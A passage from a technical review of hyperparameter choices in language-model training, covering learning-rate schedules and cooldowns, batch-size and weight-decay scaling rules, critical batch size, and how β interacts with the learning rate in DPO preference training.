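| Joint law for size and tokens | 15 to 20 constant-rate runs, or several times as many finished ones | Different batch sizes; models with a different ratio of width to depth |
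| Transfer from a proxy, with a token rule | 5 on the proxy | Anywhere that one of the combined rules fails |

In practice, studies often use more runs. Zhou and colleagues tried seven rates at each of four model sizes, which makes 28 runs for a full grid. *Let's Scale Step by Step* used five proxy runs, which together took about 1% as much compute as the final model. Repeating the search at two larger widths would have raised the tuning compute nearly fivefold, so the researchers relied on muP for width and fitted only the token trend.

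They then trained the final model, with 155 billion total parameters, on 10 trillion tokens at the predicted rate. Its loss fell smoothly, and it did well on benchmarks for a model trained with that much compute. So the rate worked, but a rate half as high might have worked better. They estimated that testing this by sweeping five rates over 10 trillion tokens, even on a model a tenth of the size, would take about half as much compute as training the full model.

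## Matching the learning-rate schedule to the run length

Most learning-rate schedules reach their lowest rate at a planned final step, and much of the improvement in loss comes as the rate falls. A model saved halfway through a long run hasn't had that improvement yet, so it can look worse than a model from a run planned to be half as long, even though both were trained on the same amount of text.

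### Three common schedules

Let T be the total number of steps, W the number of warmup steps and η_max the peak rate. Each schedule rises linearly to η_max over the first W steps. After that, the rate at step t is:

- cosine decay to 10%: η_max·[0.1 + 0.45·(1 + cos(π·(t − W)/(T − W)))]
- linear decay to zero: η_max·(T − t)/(T − W)
- warmup–stable–decay (WSD): η_max until the last C steps, then η_max·(T − t)/C

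In the first two schedules, T affects the learning rate at every step after warmup. In WSD, T matters only once the final decay, or cooldown, begins, so a team can decide late in a run when to stop.

### Checkpoints and finished runs

Take a cosine run of 20,000 steps with a peak rate of 0.001, and ignore the warmup. At step 10,000 its rate is still 0.00055, while a run planned for 10,000 steps has come down to 0.0001. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss exceeds its floor by

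0.2/√S + 100·η

where S is the sum of the learning rates so far and η is the current rate. As in the formula for longer runs, the first term is what the model still has to learn and the second is noise.

| Model | S | Still to learn | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint at step 10,000 of 20,000 | 8.4 | 0.069 | 0.055 | 0.124 |
| Finished run of 10,000 steps | 5.5 | 0.085 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
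| Finished run of 20,000 steps | 11.0 | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.070 |

The checkpoint has learned more than the finished short run, but the noise in its loss hides this. Between the two finished runs, doubling the number of steps lowers the loss by 0.025. Using the checkpoint in place of the finished short run would give a gain of 0.054, more than twice as much. A curve of loss against tokens from a single cosine run has the same distortion, because only its last point comes from a finished run.

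In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues tested cosine cycles 1, 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 5 times as long as the run. The loss was noticeably worse once the cycle was more than 25% too long. By the cosine formula, a cycle 25% too long leaves the final rate at 19% of the peak instead of 10%, and one five times too long leaves it at 91%. Small errors in the planned run length are therefore fairly harmless, but a checkpoint from the halfway point is well outside the safe range, because the cycle is twice as long as the training completed so far.

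### Branching cooldowns from one long run

With WSD, researchers can train one long run, the trunk, at a constant learning rate and save checkpoints along the way. They then run a separate cooldown from each checkpoint to get a finished model for each token budget.

In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) found that, for models with 210 million parameters, a constant learning rate followed by a linear cooldown over the last 20% of steps almost exactly matched cosine decay to 10% of the peak at several run lengths. The best constant rate was about half the best cosine peak, so a team that switches schedules should also retune the peak. A cooldown in which the rate falls as one minus the square root of the fraction of the cooldown completed did slightly better than a linear one.

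The linear cooldown also matched cosine for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, with average benchmark scores of 46.20 for the cooldown and 46.26 for cosine. The two matched for an 8-billion-parameter model as well, but that run used only 12 billion tokens, or 1.5 per parameter, so it is weak evidence about long training at that size.

The saving depends on how the token budgets are spaced. If each cooldown takes a fraction f of its budget, separate runs cost the sum of all the budgets, while branching costs

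(1 − f)·(largest budget) + f·(sum of all budgets)

For budgets of 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter with 10% cooldowns, branching uses 42% as much compute as separate runs. Hägele and colleagues get the same ratio when they estimate the compute for the Chinchilla experiments, 2.36 × 10²³ FLOPs instead of 5.59 × 10²³. They also report saving about half the compute in their own experiments, though the formula gives a saving of 40% for the budgets and cooldowns they used. Branching saves much less when the budgets are widely spaced, only 8% for 2, 20 and 200 billion tokens with 20% cooldowns, because the longest run uses most of the compute either way.

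Averaging saved copies of the model can be used instead of a cooldown. In the same experiments, averaging over windows of up to 2,500 steps greatly improved the constant-rate model without extra training, but it didn't fully match a cooldown.

### Decaying to zero

How far the rate should fall is a separate question. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, recommend linear decay to zero. These are their validation losses for a model with 610 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter:

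| Peak rate | Constant after warmup | Linear to 10% | Linear to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0081 | 3.035 | 2.667 | 2.605 |
| 0.0040 | 2.850 | 2.606 | **2.571** |
| 0.0020 | 2.768 | **2.591** | 2.573 |
| 0.0010 | 2.722 | 2.600 | 2.590 |
| 0.0005 | **2.711** | 2.635 | 2.633 |
| 0.00025 | 2.739 | 2.710 | 2.714 |

With each schedule at its own best peak learning rate (in bold), decaying to zero beats decaying to 10% by 0.020, or 0.77%. The gap is 0.062 at the highest peak, while at the lowest, decaying to zero is slightly worse. The best peak is eight times higher for linear decay to zero than for a constant rate. A grid that varies the schedule at one fixed peak would therefore confound the effect of the schedule with that of the peak.

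Bergsma and colleagues use weight decay to explain the advantage of decaying the learning rate to zero. Weight decay shrinks the contribution of old updates at every step, so the final weights are a weighted average of past updates. With a constant learning rate η and weight decay λ, most of the average comes from the last 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 5,000 steps when η = 0.002 and λ = 0.1. Lowering the learning rate late in the run spreads the average over more updates, which cancels more noise. The high rate early on is still useful because it moves the model away from its random starting weights.

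If this is right, decaying to zero should help more in longer runs, where noise is the main obstacle, and it did. With 111 million parameters and two tokens per parameter, decaying to zero was worse than decaying to 10% of the peak at every peak learning rate tested. At 200 tokens per parameter, with the peak tuned for each schedule, it was 1.6% better. A team that picks its schedule from very short test runs could therefore pick the wrong one. Decaying to zero also beat a tuned WSD schedule by 0.84% for the 610-million-parameter model at 80 tokens per parameter.

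The most striking claim for decaying the learning rate to zero is that it saves 60% of compute. A 610-million-parameter model reached a lower loss with 80 tokens per parameter and decay to zero than with 200 tokens per parameter and decay to 10% of the peak rate. But both runs used the same peak rate, and the best peak for the 10% schedule falls as runs get longer. In the smaller model at 200 tokens per parameter, the advantage of decay to zero was 2.8% at that shared peak and 1.6% after tuning, so over two-fifths of it came from a mistuned peak rate. The saving is therefore probably well below 60%.

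Other studies mostly support decaying the learning rate below 10% of its peak, at least for the loss. Defazio (2026), in *ScheduleFree+*, found that decay to 10% was suboptimal for cosine schedules, and that linear decay consistently beat WSD when he tuned both for the same run length. Hägele and colleagues also got a lower loss by decaying cosine close to zero, but their billion-parameter model's benchmark score fell slightly, from 46.26 to 45.88. Hoffmann and colleagues, however, slightly preferred 10%. Bergsma and colleagues suggest that results favoring 10% can come from runs that are too short or from a peak tuned for the weaker decay.

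For a grid, the cost of using WSD may not matter, as long as every cell loses about the same 0.8%.

### What branching leaves coupled

A trunk has a single peak rate, but short budgets usually need a higher rate than long ones. Bergsma and colleagues found that the best WSD peak was lower at 80 tokens per parameter than in shorter runs. They argue that schedules with long constant phases are the most sensitive to run length, because they can't combine a high early rate with a long, gradual decay. It's unclear how large this effect is in general, because studies with constant rates and with cosine decay have found similar exponents for run length.

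With an exponent of −0.32, the best learning rates for two budgets that differ by a factor of eight are about one doubling apart. A trunk rate midway between them is off by half a doubling at each end, which raises the loss by about 0.002 if the curvature is 0.01. If the budgets differ by a factor of a hundred, the increase is about 0.011. A designer who needs more precision can train two or three trunks at different rates, run cooldowns from each and keep the best result at each budget.

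The best cooldown length also depends on run length, but getting it wrong does less harm. In a 124-million-parameter model, Hägele and colleagues found that the cooldown had to take up 10% to 20% of the run to beat cosine, and that the benefit levelled off at around 20%. In a run of 200,000 steps, a 5% cooldown nearly matched cosine. In *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025) carried a schedule over to runs 1.5 to 4 times as long and found that adapting the cooldown length helped only slightly.

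Models that branch from one trunk also share its random seed and early data. An unlucky start affects all of them, so repeating the experiment with another seed requires a new trunk.

### A search over 4,842 schedules

Mlodozeniec and colleagues searched for the best schedule without assuming a cosine or linear shape. They divided the training of a 121-million-parameter model into 16 intervals of 77 million tokens. After each interval, the learning rate could stay the same or drop to a lower value on a list of five, from 0.0015 to about 0.00004. This gave 4,842 schedules. Those that began the same way shared checkpoints, which kept the search under 7,000 GPU-hours.

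Across five training budgets between 155 million and 1.24 billion tokens, the best schedule for a shorter budget was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer one. A short run needs a low learning rate at its end, but a longer run still benefits from a high rate at that point.

The search was coarse, particularly for the shortest budget, which had two intervals and only 15 possible schedules. The longest budget was only about 10 tokens per parameter. Still, the result is strong evidence against using checkpoints from one run to stand in for runs at several token budgets, whatever the shape of its schedule. It isn't evidence against branching, because each branched model gets its own cooldown.

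*Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by analyzing a simplified model. For easier tasks, the best schedule has a fixed shape as a function of the fraction of the run completed, and its height falls as a power of the run length. Extending a run on these tasks therefore means stretching the schedule and lowering it.

### Predicting the loss from the whole schedule

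The Chinchilla formula predicts the final loss from parameters and tokens alone, so it applies only to runs with comparable schedules. Newer laws take the learning rate at every step as an input. Tissue and colleagues proposed an early one in 2024, in which the loss falls as the sum of the learning rates grows and falls further as the rate comes down. The Multi-Power Law of Luo and colleagues (2025) refines this idea. According to *Puro-2B* (2026), it combines one power law for cumulative training progress with a separate power-law response to each reduction in the rate, and researchers can fit it with a few runs.

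The functional scaling law of Li and colleagues (2025) resembles the invented formula above. In this law, a higher learning rate speeds up learning, but each step also adds noise in proportion to the square of its rate. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tests whether the law still works when the training method changes. It replaces the learning rate with an effective rate, which also depends on the size of the weights. A law fitted with the effective rate to runs that used some methods of controlling weight size also worked for a method left out of the fit.

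For grid design, these laws are most useful as a check, because a law fitted to a few runs can estimate how much of the difference between two cells comes from their schedules. But the fit is specific to one model and dataset, and *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) warns that even the exponent of a scaling law can depend on the schedule. If the grid varies the data or the architecture, the law may need a new fit for each variant, which takes up much of the compute it would have saved.

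### Optimisers without a schedule

Schedule-free optimisers replace the decay with averaging. They keep two versions of the weights: z, which takes the training steps, and x, the running average of z. They calculate each gradient g at a mixture of the two:

y = (1 − β)·z + β·x

z_new = z − η·g(y)

Here β is a mixing weight, typically 0.9. The final model is x, which can be used at any step, so one run can in principle produce the whole curve over token budgets.

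In early experiments on 210-million-parameter language models, Hägele and colleagues found that one choice of the optimiser's momentum settings made the loss rise towards the end of training. Another choice worked very well, but a cooldown matched or beat both.

Defazio's revised version, ScheduleFree+, also sets its own step size, so it needs no learning-rate sweep. He compared it with linear decay at a tuned peak rate:

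| Tokens per parameter | Model sizes | ScheduleFree+ compared with linear decay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 million to 2 billion | Better for smaller models, slightly worse for larger ones |
| 100 | 120 million to 2 billion | Better except at 2 billion |
| 1,000 | 120 million to 1 billion | Better at every size |

ScheduleFree+ beat WSD at every size in the two shorter sets of runs. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, the 120-million-parameter model needed a 45% longer run with linear decay to match the loss it reached with ScheduleFree+, so ScheduleFree+ cut training time by 31%. These results come from the method's developer and need independent replication.

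ScheduleFree+ still has settings that depend on run length. In the longest runs, β rose gradually from 0.8 to 0.965 on a schedule tied to the planned final step. The method kept its advantage in long runs without this increase, but low values of β did better early in training and high values did better later. Weighting recent steps more heavily in the average helped beyond about 30 billion tokens and slightly hurt before that. Anyone who takes all of a grid's token budgets from one such run should therefore hold β constant and compare at least the shortest and longest budgets with separately tuned runs.

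## Changing batch size and weight decay along with the learning rate

The experiments on run length mostly kept the batch size fixed, but teams often have to change it because they get more processors or because a larger model leaves less memory for text. The best learning rate and weight decay then change too. Researchers have proposed several conflicting rules for adjusting them.

### Gradient noise and the square-root rule

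The gradient for a batch is the average of the gradients for its examples. Each example's gradient differs at random from the average over all text, and averaging B of them divides the typical error by √B. Making the batch four times as large therefore halves the error and, with the same token budget, cuts the number of steps to a quarter.

Malladi and colleagues (2022) derived a rule for Adam by approximating training with a stochastic differential equation, which describes a path that combines steady drift with continuous random motion. They chose the settings so that, for the same amount of text, the weights follow statistically the same path at any batch size. Mlodozeniec and colleagues extended the rule to AdamW's weight decay.

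The derivation resembles their random-walk argument for longer runs. Suppose that each gradient consists of a small useful part g and much larger noise of typical size σ. Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, which is then about σ, so one step changes a weight w by

−η·g/σ − η·e − η·λ·w

where e is a random number of typical size 1. Over k steps, few enough that g and w barely change, the useful moves add up to η·k·g/σ and the random moves, as before, to about η·√k. Weight decay removes a fraction η·λ·k of the weight.

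Now multiply the batch size by κ without changing the token budget, so that k becomes k/κ and σ becomes σ/√κ. The random part stays the same only if η is multiplied by √κ. That also keeps the useful part the same, because the gradients are less noisy. But weight decay now removes too little, by a factor of √κ, so λ has to be multiplied by √κ as well. (The equation printed in the paper multiplies the number of steps by κ, but the paper's own matching condition requires dividing by it.)

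Combined with their rule for run length, this multiplies both the learning rate and the weight decay by the square root of the batch factor divided by the token factor. Take a run of 10 billion tokens, with half a million tokens per batch:

| Change | Learning rate | Weight decay (PyTorch form) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.1 | 20,000 |
| Batch ×4 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 5,000 |
| Batch ×4 and tokens ×4 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 20,000 |
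| Tokens ×4 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 80,000 |

The full rule also adjusts Adam's running averages so that they cover the same amount of text. It multiplies 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ by κ, where β₁ and β₂ control how slowly past steps fade from the averages of the gradient and its square. For a batch four times as large, β₁ falls from 0.9 to 0.6. At ten times it reaches zero, so the rule in this form can't be used for larger increases.

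Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the square-root rule by sweeping the learning rate at several batch sizes, with three random seeds per setting. Loss was lowest at the same base learning rate for every batch size when they applied the rule, but the best base rate shifted as the batch grew when they didn't. The best weight decay also shifted, but the best values matched across batch sizes once they divided each value by √κ.

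### Two forms of AdamW

The original AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter proposed in 2017, shrinks each weight by a fraction λ per step, multiplied by the schedule factor, so the shrinkage doesn't depend on the peak learning rate. PyTorch's version shrinks each weight by η·λ instead, where η is the learning rate.

A run with a quarter of the steps needs four times as much shrinkage per step in either form. In PyTorch, doubling both η and λ achieves this, while in the original form λ has to be four times as large. Doubling η but leaving λ unchanged gives half the intended shrinkage in PyTorch and a quarter in the original form. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suspect that this is one reason the PyTorch form is more widely used.

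### AdamW's averaging timescale

Wang and Aitchison (2024) proposed adjusting the weight decay instead of the learning rate. They started from the 1/(η·λ) steps over which weight decay averages past updates. Dividing that number by the length of the run gives the averaging timescale, the fraction of the run that contributes most to the final weights:

τ = B/(η·λ·D)

Here B is the batch size and D the token budget, both in tokens, and η is the peak learning rate. The unchanged run in the table has a timescale of 5,000 of its 20,000 steps, or 0.25 of the run. Treating the weights as an average of past updates is imperfect, because each update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced.

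Wang and Aitchison found that in image models trained for many epochs, the best timescale, measured in epochs, changed little as the model or dataset grew. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on language models. They trained about 400 models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, using muP and decaying the learning rate linearly to zero, and varied the batch size, weight decay and token budget.

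At a fixed model size and token budget, the best timescale barely changed between batches of about 130,000 and 4 million tokens. With the learning rate fixed, λ should therefore rise in proportion to the batch size. These are the losses of their 610-million-parameter model after 12.1 billion tokens:

| Batch size, in tokens | Default settings | Learning rate tuned | Weight decay tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
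| 129,000 | 2.595 | 2.583 | 2.579 |
| 516,000 | 2.563 | 2.563 | 2.563 |
| 2.1 million | 2.599 | 2.597 | 2.592 |
| 4.1 million | 2.649 | 2.625 | 2.637 |
| 8.3 million | 2.755 | 2.754 | 2.733 |
| 16.5 million | 2.923 | 2.923 | 2.891 |

Bergsma and colleagues conclude that researchers should adjust the weight decay λ rather than the learning rate η. The learning rate can't be raised as far, because training becomes unstable above a certain value. But for batches of up to 2.1 million tokens, the two kinds of tuning give losses within 0.005 of each other, not much more than the variation between random seeds (a standard deviation of up to 0.003 in a smaller model). At 4.1 million tokens, tuning the learning rate worked better. The case for λ is stronger at the two largest batch sizes, though the loss there is poor with either kind of tuning.

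The best timescale fell as the number of tokens per parameter rose, following a power law with an exponent of about −0.52. A model trained on ten times as many tokens should therefore average over a fraction of its run about 30% as large. The fit was close, and it also predicted the results of four larger runs that Bergsma and colleagues had left out of it.

To use the law, a team tunes λ on a small model, works out the timescale, and solves for λ in the large run:

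λ = B/(η·D·τ)

For example, the 610-million-parameter model had a peak rate of about 0.002 after muP's adjustment for width. At 20 tokens per parameter, with the usual λ of 0.1 and a batch of 516,000 tokens, its timescale was about 0.21, and tuning didn't improve on it. At 200 tokens per parameter, the law gives a timescale of 0.064 and a λ of 0.033. If muP lowers η for a wider model, the formula raises λ to compensate, as Kosson and colleagues also recommend for width transfer.

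### How the rules conflict

Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, collected published rules and derived two more for the Muon optimiser. For a batch four times as large and the same token budget, in the PyTorch form, some of the main options are:

| Rule | Learning rate | Weight decay | η·λ | What it keeps fixed or optimises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root, for AdamW (Mlodozeniec and colleagues) | ×2 | ×2 | ×4 | Keeps the path of the weights through the text, if noise dominates |
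| *Power Lines*, for AdamW (Bergsma and colleagues) | ×1 | ×4 | ×4 | Keeps the learning rate and the averaging timescale |
| Differential equation, for Muon (Dang and colleagues) | ×4 | ×1 | ×4 | Keeps the path of the weights, if noise changes each update only slightly |
| Convergence bound, for Muon (Dang and colleagues) | ×2 | ×1 | ×2 | Minimises an upper limit on a measure of remaining error, with weight decay held fixed |

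The first three rules are more similar than they seem, because all of them multiply η·λ by four, which keeps the averaging timescale the same. They differ only in how they split the increase between η and λ. In the simplified equilibrium model of Kosson and colleagues, relative updates late in training depend only on the product η·λ. The split matters more early in training, when a high learning rate can make a model unstable before weight decay has had time to take effect.

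The two AdamW rules conflict more seriously when the token budget changes. If a model of fixed size trains on four times as many tokens with the same batch size, Mlodozeniec and colleagues halve both η and λ, so the product falls to a quarter and the timescale stays constant. Bergsma and colleagues keep η and roughly halve λ, which roughly halves the product. If the model grows in proportion to the token budget, the timescale stays constant under both rules.

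For small models trained on a lot of text, *Power Lines* has the better evidence about weight decay, because its experiments varied λ directly and covered 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. But Bergsma and colleagues didn't sweep every combination of η and λ at large scale, so changing both could work better.

A learning-rate rule can also depend on whether the weight decay changes. If λ stays at its default, η must rise in proportion to the batch size, not its square root, to keep the best timescale. Bergsma and colleagues see signs of this in the results of Bjorck and colleagues, where doubling the batch size appears to have roughly doubled the best learning rate, but this is weak evidence because they read it off a plot. Loshchilov and Hutter had suggested another rule, raising λ with the square root of the batch size in their original form of AdamW, but they didn't test it systematically.

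### The critical batch size

No adjustment of the learning rate or weight decay makes up for a batch that is far too large. Once a batch has averaged away most of the noise, adding more text to it improves each step very little. The critical batch size, B_crit, marks roughly where this happens. If D_min is the smallest number of tokens that can reach a given loss, a batch of size B needs about

D = D_min·(1 + B/B_crit)

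| Batch size ÷ critical size | Tokens needed ÷ minimum | Steps needed ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

To measure the critical batch size, Bergsma and colleagues trained models to several token budgets at each batch size, because a checkpoint from a longer run can't substitute for a finished shorter one. They then fitted a curve of loss against tokens for each batch size and used the curves to find how many tokens each needed to reach the same loss.

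They found that the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the token budget, and that the batch size with the lowest loss grows roughly as the token budget to the power 0.4. Neither depended on model size once they accounted for tokens. This favours the view that the best batch size depends on tokens over the view that it depends on total compute. A power law in compute fitted their results only when they held either the model size or the number of tokens per parameter fixed. Zhang and colleagues (2024) had found nearly the same exponent for the critical batch size, 0.47, with a constant learning rate and no weight decay.

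For the 12.1 billion tokens in the loss table, the fitted law gives a critical batch size of about 4 million tokens. Beyond the critical size, the best λ stopped rising in proportion to batch size and eventually levelled off or fell. The law also fits an older result from LAMB, an optimiser designed for large batches. Its developers trained a text-encoding model on about 85 billion tokens, for which Bergsma and colleagues estimate a critical size of about 12 million. Increasing the batch from 8.4 to 16.8 million tokens did not speed up training further.

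### Very small batches

The loss got worse below a certain batch size, although according to the formula, smaller batches should never need more tokens. Even with tuned weight decay, the 610-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.579 with 129,000 tokens per batch, compared with 2.563 at 516,000.

Bergsma and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that Adam's β settings also need tuning. They kept β₂ at 0.95 throughout, but the square-root rule would raise it to 0.9875 for a batch a quarter as large. Porian and colleagues had to tune β₂ for small models with small batches, which makes this explanation plausible.

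### Muon and the limits of a single exponent

Dang and colleagues combined different ways of scaling the learning rates, weight decay and averaging coefficients to see whether any rule works for Muon. Because Muon handles only the weight matrices, they trained the other weights with AdamW. They tested 216 rules on a language model trained on 1.7 billion tokens and 648 on an image classifier.

The best overall rule for the language model kept the learning rates fixed and raised the matrix weight decay in proportion to the batch size, as in *Power Lines*. For the image classifier, the best rule raised the learning rates with the square root of the batch size and left the weight decay alone. In the language-model experiments, square-root scaling of the learning rates did best at 256,000 and 512,000 tokens per batch, while fixed rates did best at 1 and 2 million. At the two larger sizes, both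 theoretical Muon rules did worse than leaving the other hyperparameters unchanged.

The large-batch failures may be due more to batch size than to Muon. The law fitted by Bergsma and colleagues gives a critical batch size of about 1.8 million for 1.7 billion tokens, though they used a different optimiser and dataset. The rules therefore failed close to the batch size at which further noise reduction stops being useful.

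Dang and colleagues explain the changing exponent with a simplified optimiser that moves each weight a fixed distance η in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. If noise dominates, the sign is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and this advantage grows as √B, where B is the batch size. The average useful move per step is then proportional to η·√B. Because the number of steps falls as 1/B, η has to grow as √B to make the same progress. If the useful gradient dominates, the sign is nearly always right whatever the batch size, so η has to grow in proportion to B to make up for having fewer steps.

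Both cases can occur in one model, because some directions in weight space are noisier than others. No single learning-rate exponent would have suited all the directions in a language model that Dang and colleagues trained. Partway through training, they increased the batch size 16-fold and the learning rate 4-fold, following the square-root rule, which raised the loss. In some runs, they kept the small-batch updates in the 768 directions, out of about 85 million, where the loss curved most steeply. For most starting points, this removed between 35% and 59.5% of the added loss over the next 1,024 small-batch steps, while doing the same in 768 random directions changed it by at most 3%. The effect disappeared near the end of training.

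### Changing weight decay during a run

*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* is about the course of weight decay within a run, not about batch size, which stayed at 524,288 tokens. Apte multiplies the usual shrinkage by the current learning rate divided by its peak:

shrinkage at step t = η_t·λ·(η_t/η_max)

When a schedule has cut the learning rate to a tenth of its peak, standard weight decay shrinks the weights a tenth as fast as it did at the peak, and Apte's version shrinks them a hundredth as fast. Defazio had proposed the same change in 2025 to counter a rise in gradient size late in training.

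Apte used Muon to train four mixture-of-experts models with 73 to 932 million total parameters on 600 to 650 tokens per active parameter. The new version lowered the loss by 0.045 to 0.056 and reached the standard version's best loss in 22% to 29% fewer steps, with the largest reduction for the largest model.

Both versions used λ = 0.1 and the same peak learning rate, so the gain could be smaller once each is tuned. Over a cosine decay to 10%, Apte's version applies about 27% less weight decay in total, so a lower constant λ might achieve part of the improvement. The weights in the largest model also ended up about five times as large as under standard weight decay, which made the last updates much smaller relative to the weights. That resembles decaying the learning rate further, which helped long runs in the *Straight to Zero* experiments. A fair test would give each version its own best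 λ and final learning rate.

Apte's cube-root rule for longer runs rounds the exponent of −0.32 that Bjorck and colleagues recommend. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the rule's other source, reports the same exponent for a 208-million-parameter model trained on 10 to 166 billion tokens. The model's training method keeps the weights at a fixed size instead of using weight decay. The paper suggests that the exponent might be universal, but Bjorck and colleagues had found much steeper exponents for their smallest models.

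Apte checked the cube-root rule by sweeping AdamW's learning rate on a small model for 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps, and the best rates lined up after rescaling. But over that fourfold range, the cube-root and square-root rules differ by only about 26%, which is hard to detect in a sweep. The largest Muon run lasted 376,000 steps, where the two rules differ by a factor of two. If the square-root rule is closer to the truth, both versions of weight decay were tested at about twice their best learning rate, which may have hurt one more than the other.

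## Setting regularisation strength and learning rate in preference training

Preference training adjusts a language model to favour the kinds of answers that people, or other models, have preferred. Most methods include a coefficient, β, meant to set the strength of regularisation, which keeps the model close to the original. In some methods, β also changes the size of the training steps. In those methods, comparing several values of β at one learning rate doesn't isolate the effect of regularisation.

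### From a KL penalty to DPO

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), researchers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model (the policy, π) to write answers y to prompts x that earn a high reward r, while staying close to a fixed copy of the starting model (the reference, π_ref). They maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

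The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models are identical. At a KL of 0.83 per token, the policy typically gives its own tokens about e^0.83, or 2.3, times the probability that the reference gives them. (This β has nothing to do with AdamW's β₁ and β₂.)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. For any reward, the policy that maximises the objective is

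π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = β·log(π/π_ref) + β·log Z(x). Now suppose that an annotator prefers answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Both answers respond to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels and the probability becomes σ(β·Δ), where

Δ = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

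This margin measures how much training has raised the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO minimises the negative logarithm of that probability over a dataset of pairs:

L = −log σ(β·Δ) = log(1 + e^(−β·Δ))

### Two effects of β in DPO

Differentiating the loss with respect to the margin gives

∂L/∂Δ = −β·e^(−βΔ)/(1 + e^(−βΔ)) = −β·σ(−βΔ)

The β inside the sigmoid determines how far training has to separate two answers before their pair contributes little to the gradient. The factor σ(−βΔ) starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.1 when βΔ reaches 2.2, so the margin Δ has to reach 22 for β = 0.1 and 220 for β = 0.01. People have this effect in mind when they choose a small β to let the model move further.

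The β in front of the sigmoid multiplies the gradient. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight by the learning rate η times the gradient, so its first step is proportional to η·β/2. Cutting β tenfold therefore shrinks that step tenfold, as cutting η tenfold would.

Most variants of DPO share this factor. In IPO, however, which aims for a fixed margin, the first gradient is −1/β, so lowering β makes the first step larger. At β = 0.1, the initial gradients with respect to the margin are −0.05 for DPO and −10 for IPO, so an SGD comparison that uses the same β and learning rate for both would be unfair.

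Kruzhilov (2026) measured this effect on training in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* by training Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences. The runs used SGD with a learning rate of 0.0002, and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. As β rose from 0.0005 to 0.01, the initial gradients were proportional to β to within about 2%.

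The final KL per token rose from 0.04 at β = 0.0005 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, then fell to 0.54 at β = 0.01. A denser sweep put the peak at about 1.00, with β between 0.0025 and 0.003. This suggests that β controls more than the pull towards the reference, because otherwise the smallest β should have let the model move furthest.

Kruzhilov explains the peak with a stopping rule. Training on a pair effectively ends when the size of its gradient, β·σ(−βΔ), falls to a tolerance c, which stands for gradient noise, learning-rate decay and the limited number of steps. Solving for the margin gives

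Δ\* = (1/β)·log(β/c − 1), if β is greater than 2c

If β is at most 2c, the gradient starts at or below the tolerance, and the formula predicts no learning at all. Above this dead zone, the predicted margin rises to a peak at about 4.6c and then falls. With a tolerance of 0.0006:

| β | Predicted margin | Measured average margin | Measured KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 (dead zone) | 16 | 0.04 |
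| 0.001 | 0 (dead zone) | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 462 | 152 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 15 | 0.02 |

The formula roughly predicts the shape of the measured results. Most measured margins outside the dead zone are about a third of the predicted ones, but the formula describes one idealised pair and the measurements average over about 1,900 pairs. The position of the peak isn't evidence for the formula, because Kruzhilov used that peak to estimate the tolerance. The formula also overstates the dead zone, since the model moved a fair distance at β = 0.001.

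The tolerance is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so doubling the rate should halve the β at which the model moves furthest, from about 0.0028 to 0.0014. This sweep used only one learning rate, so it can't test that prediction.

### Loss values at different β

DPO's loss depends on β and the margin only through their product. A run with β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 has the same loss, 0.474, as a run with β = 0.02 and a margin of 25.

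Kruzhilov produced such a pair of runs on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by a language model. One used β = 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.001, and the other used β = 0.02 with a rate of 0.0005. After six epochs, their validation losses were 0.521 and 0.522, but their KL per token was 0.81 and 0.28. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of instruction following, differed by about 14 percentage points. But matching η·β doesn't always produce matching losses. On another dataset, HH-RLHF, two runs with the same η·β had different loss curves.

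The same policy can also have very different losses at different values of β. With a margin of 20, the loss is 0.60 at β = 0.01 and 0.13 at β = 0.1. Choosing β by the lowest validation loss therefore favours large values, whatever the model has learned. At a very small β, the loss stays close to its starting value of log 2 (0.693), even if the model changes a lot. Researchers comparing values of β need a measure that doesn't depend on each run's β, such as the average margin, the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, or a pair loss that uses β = 1 for every run.

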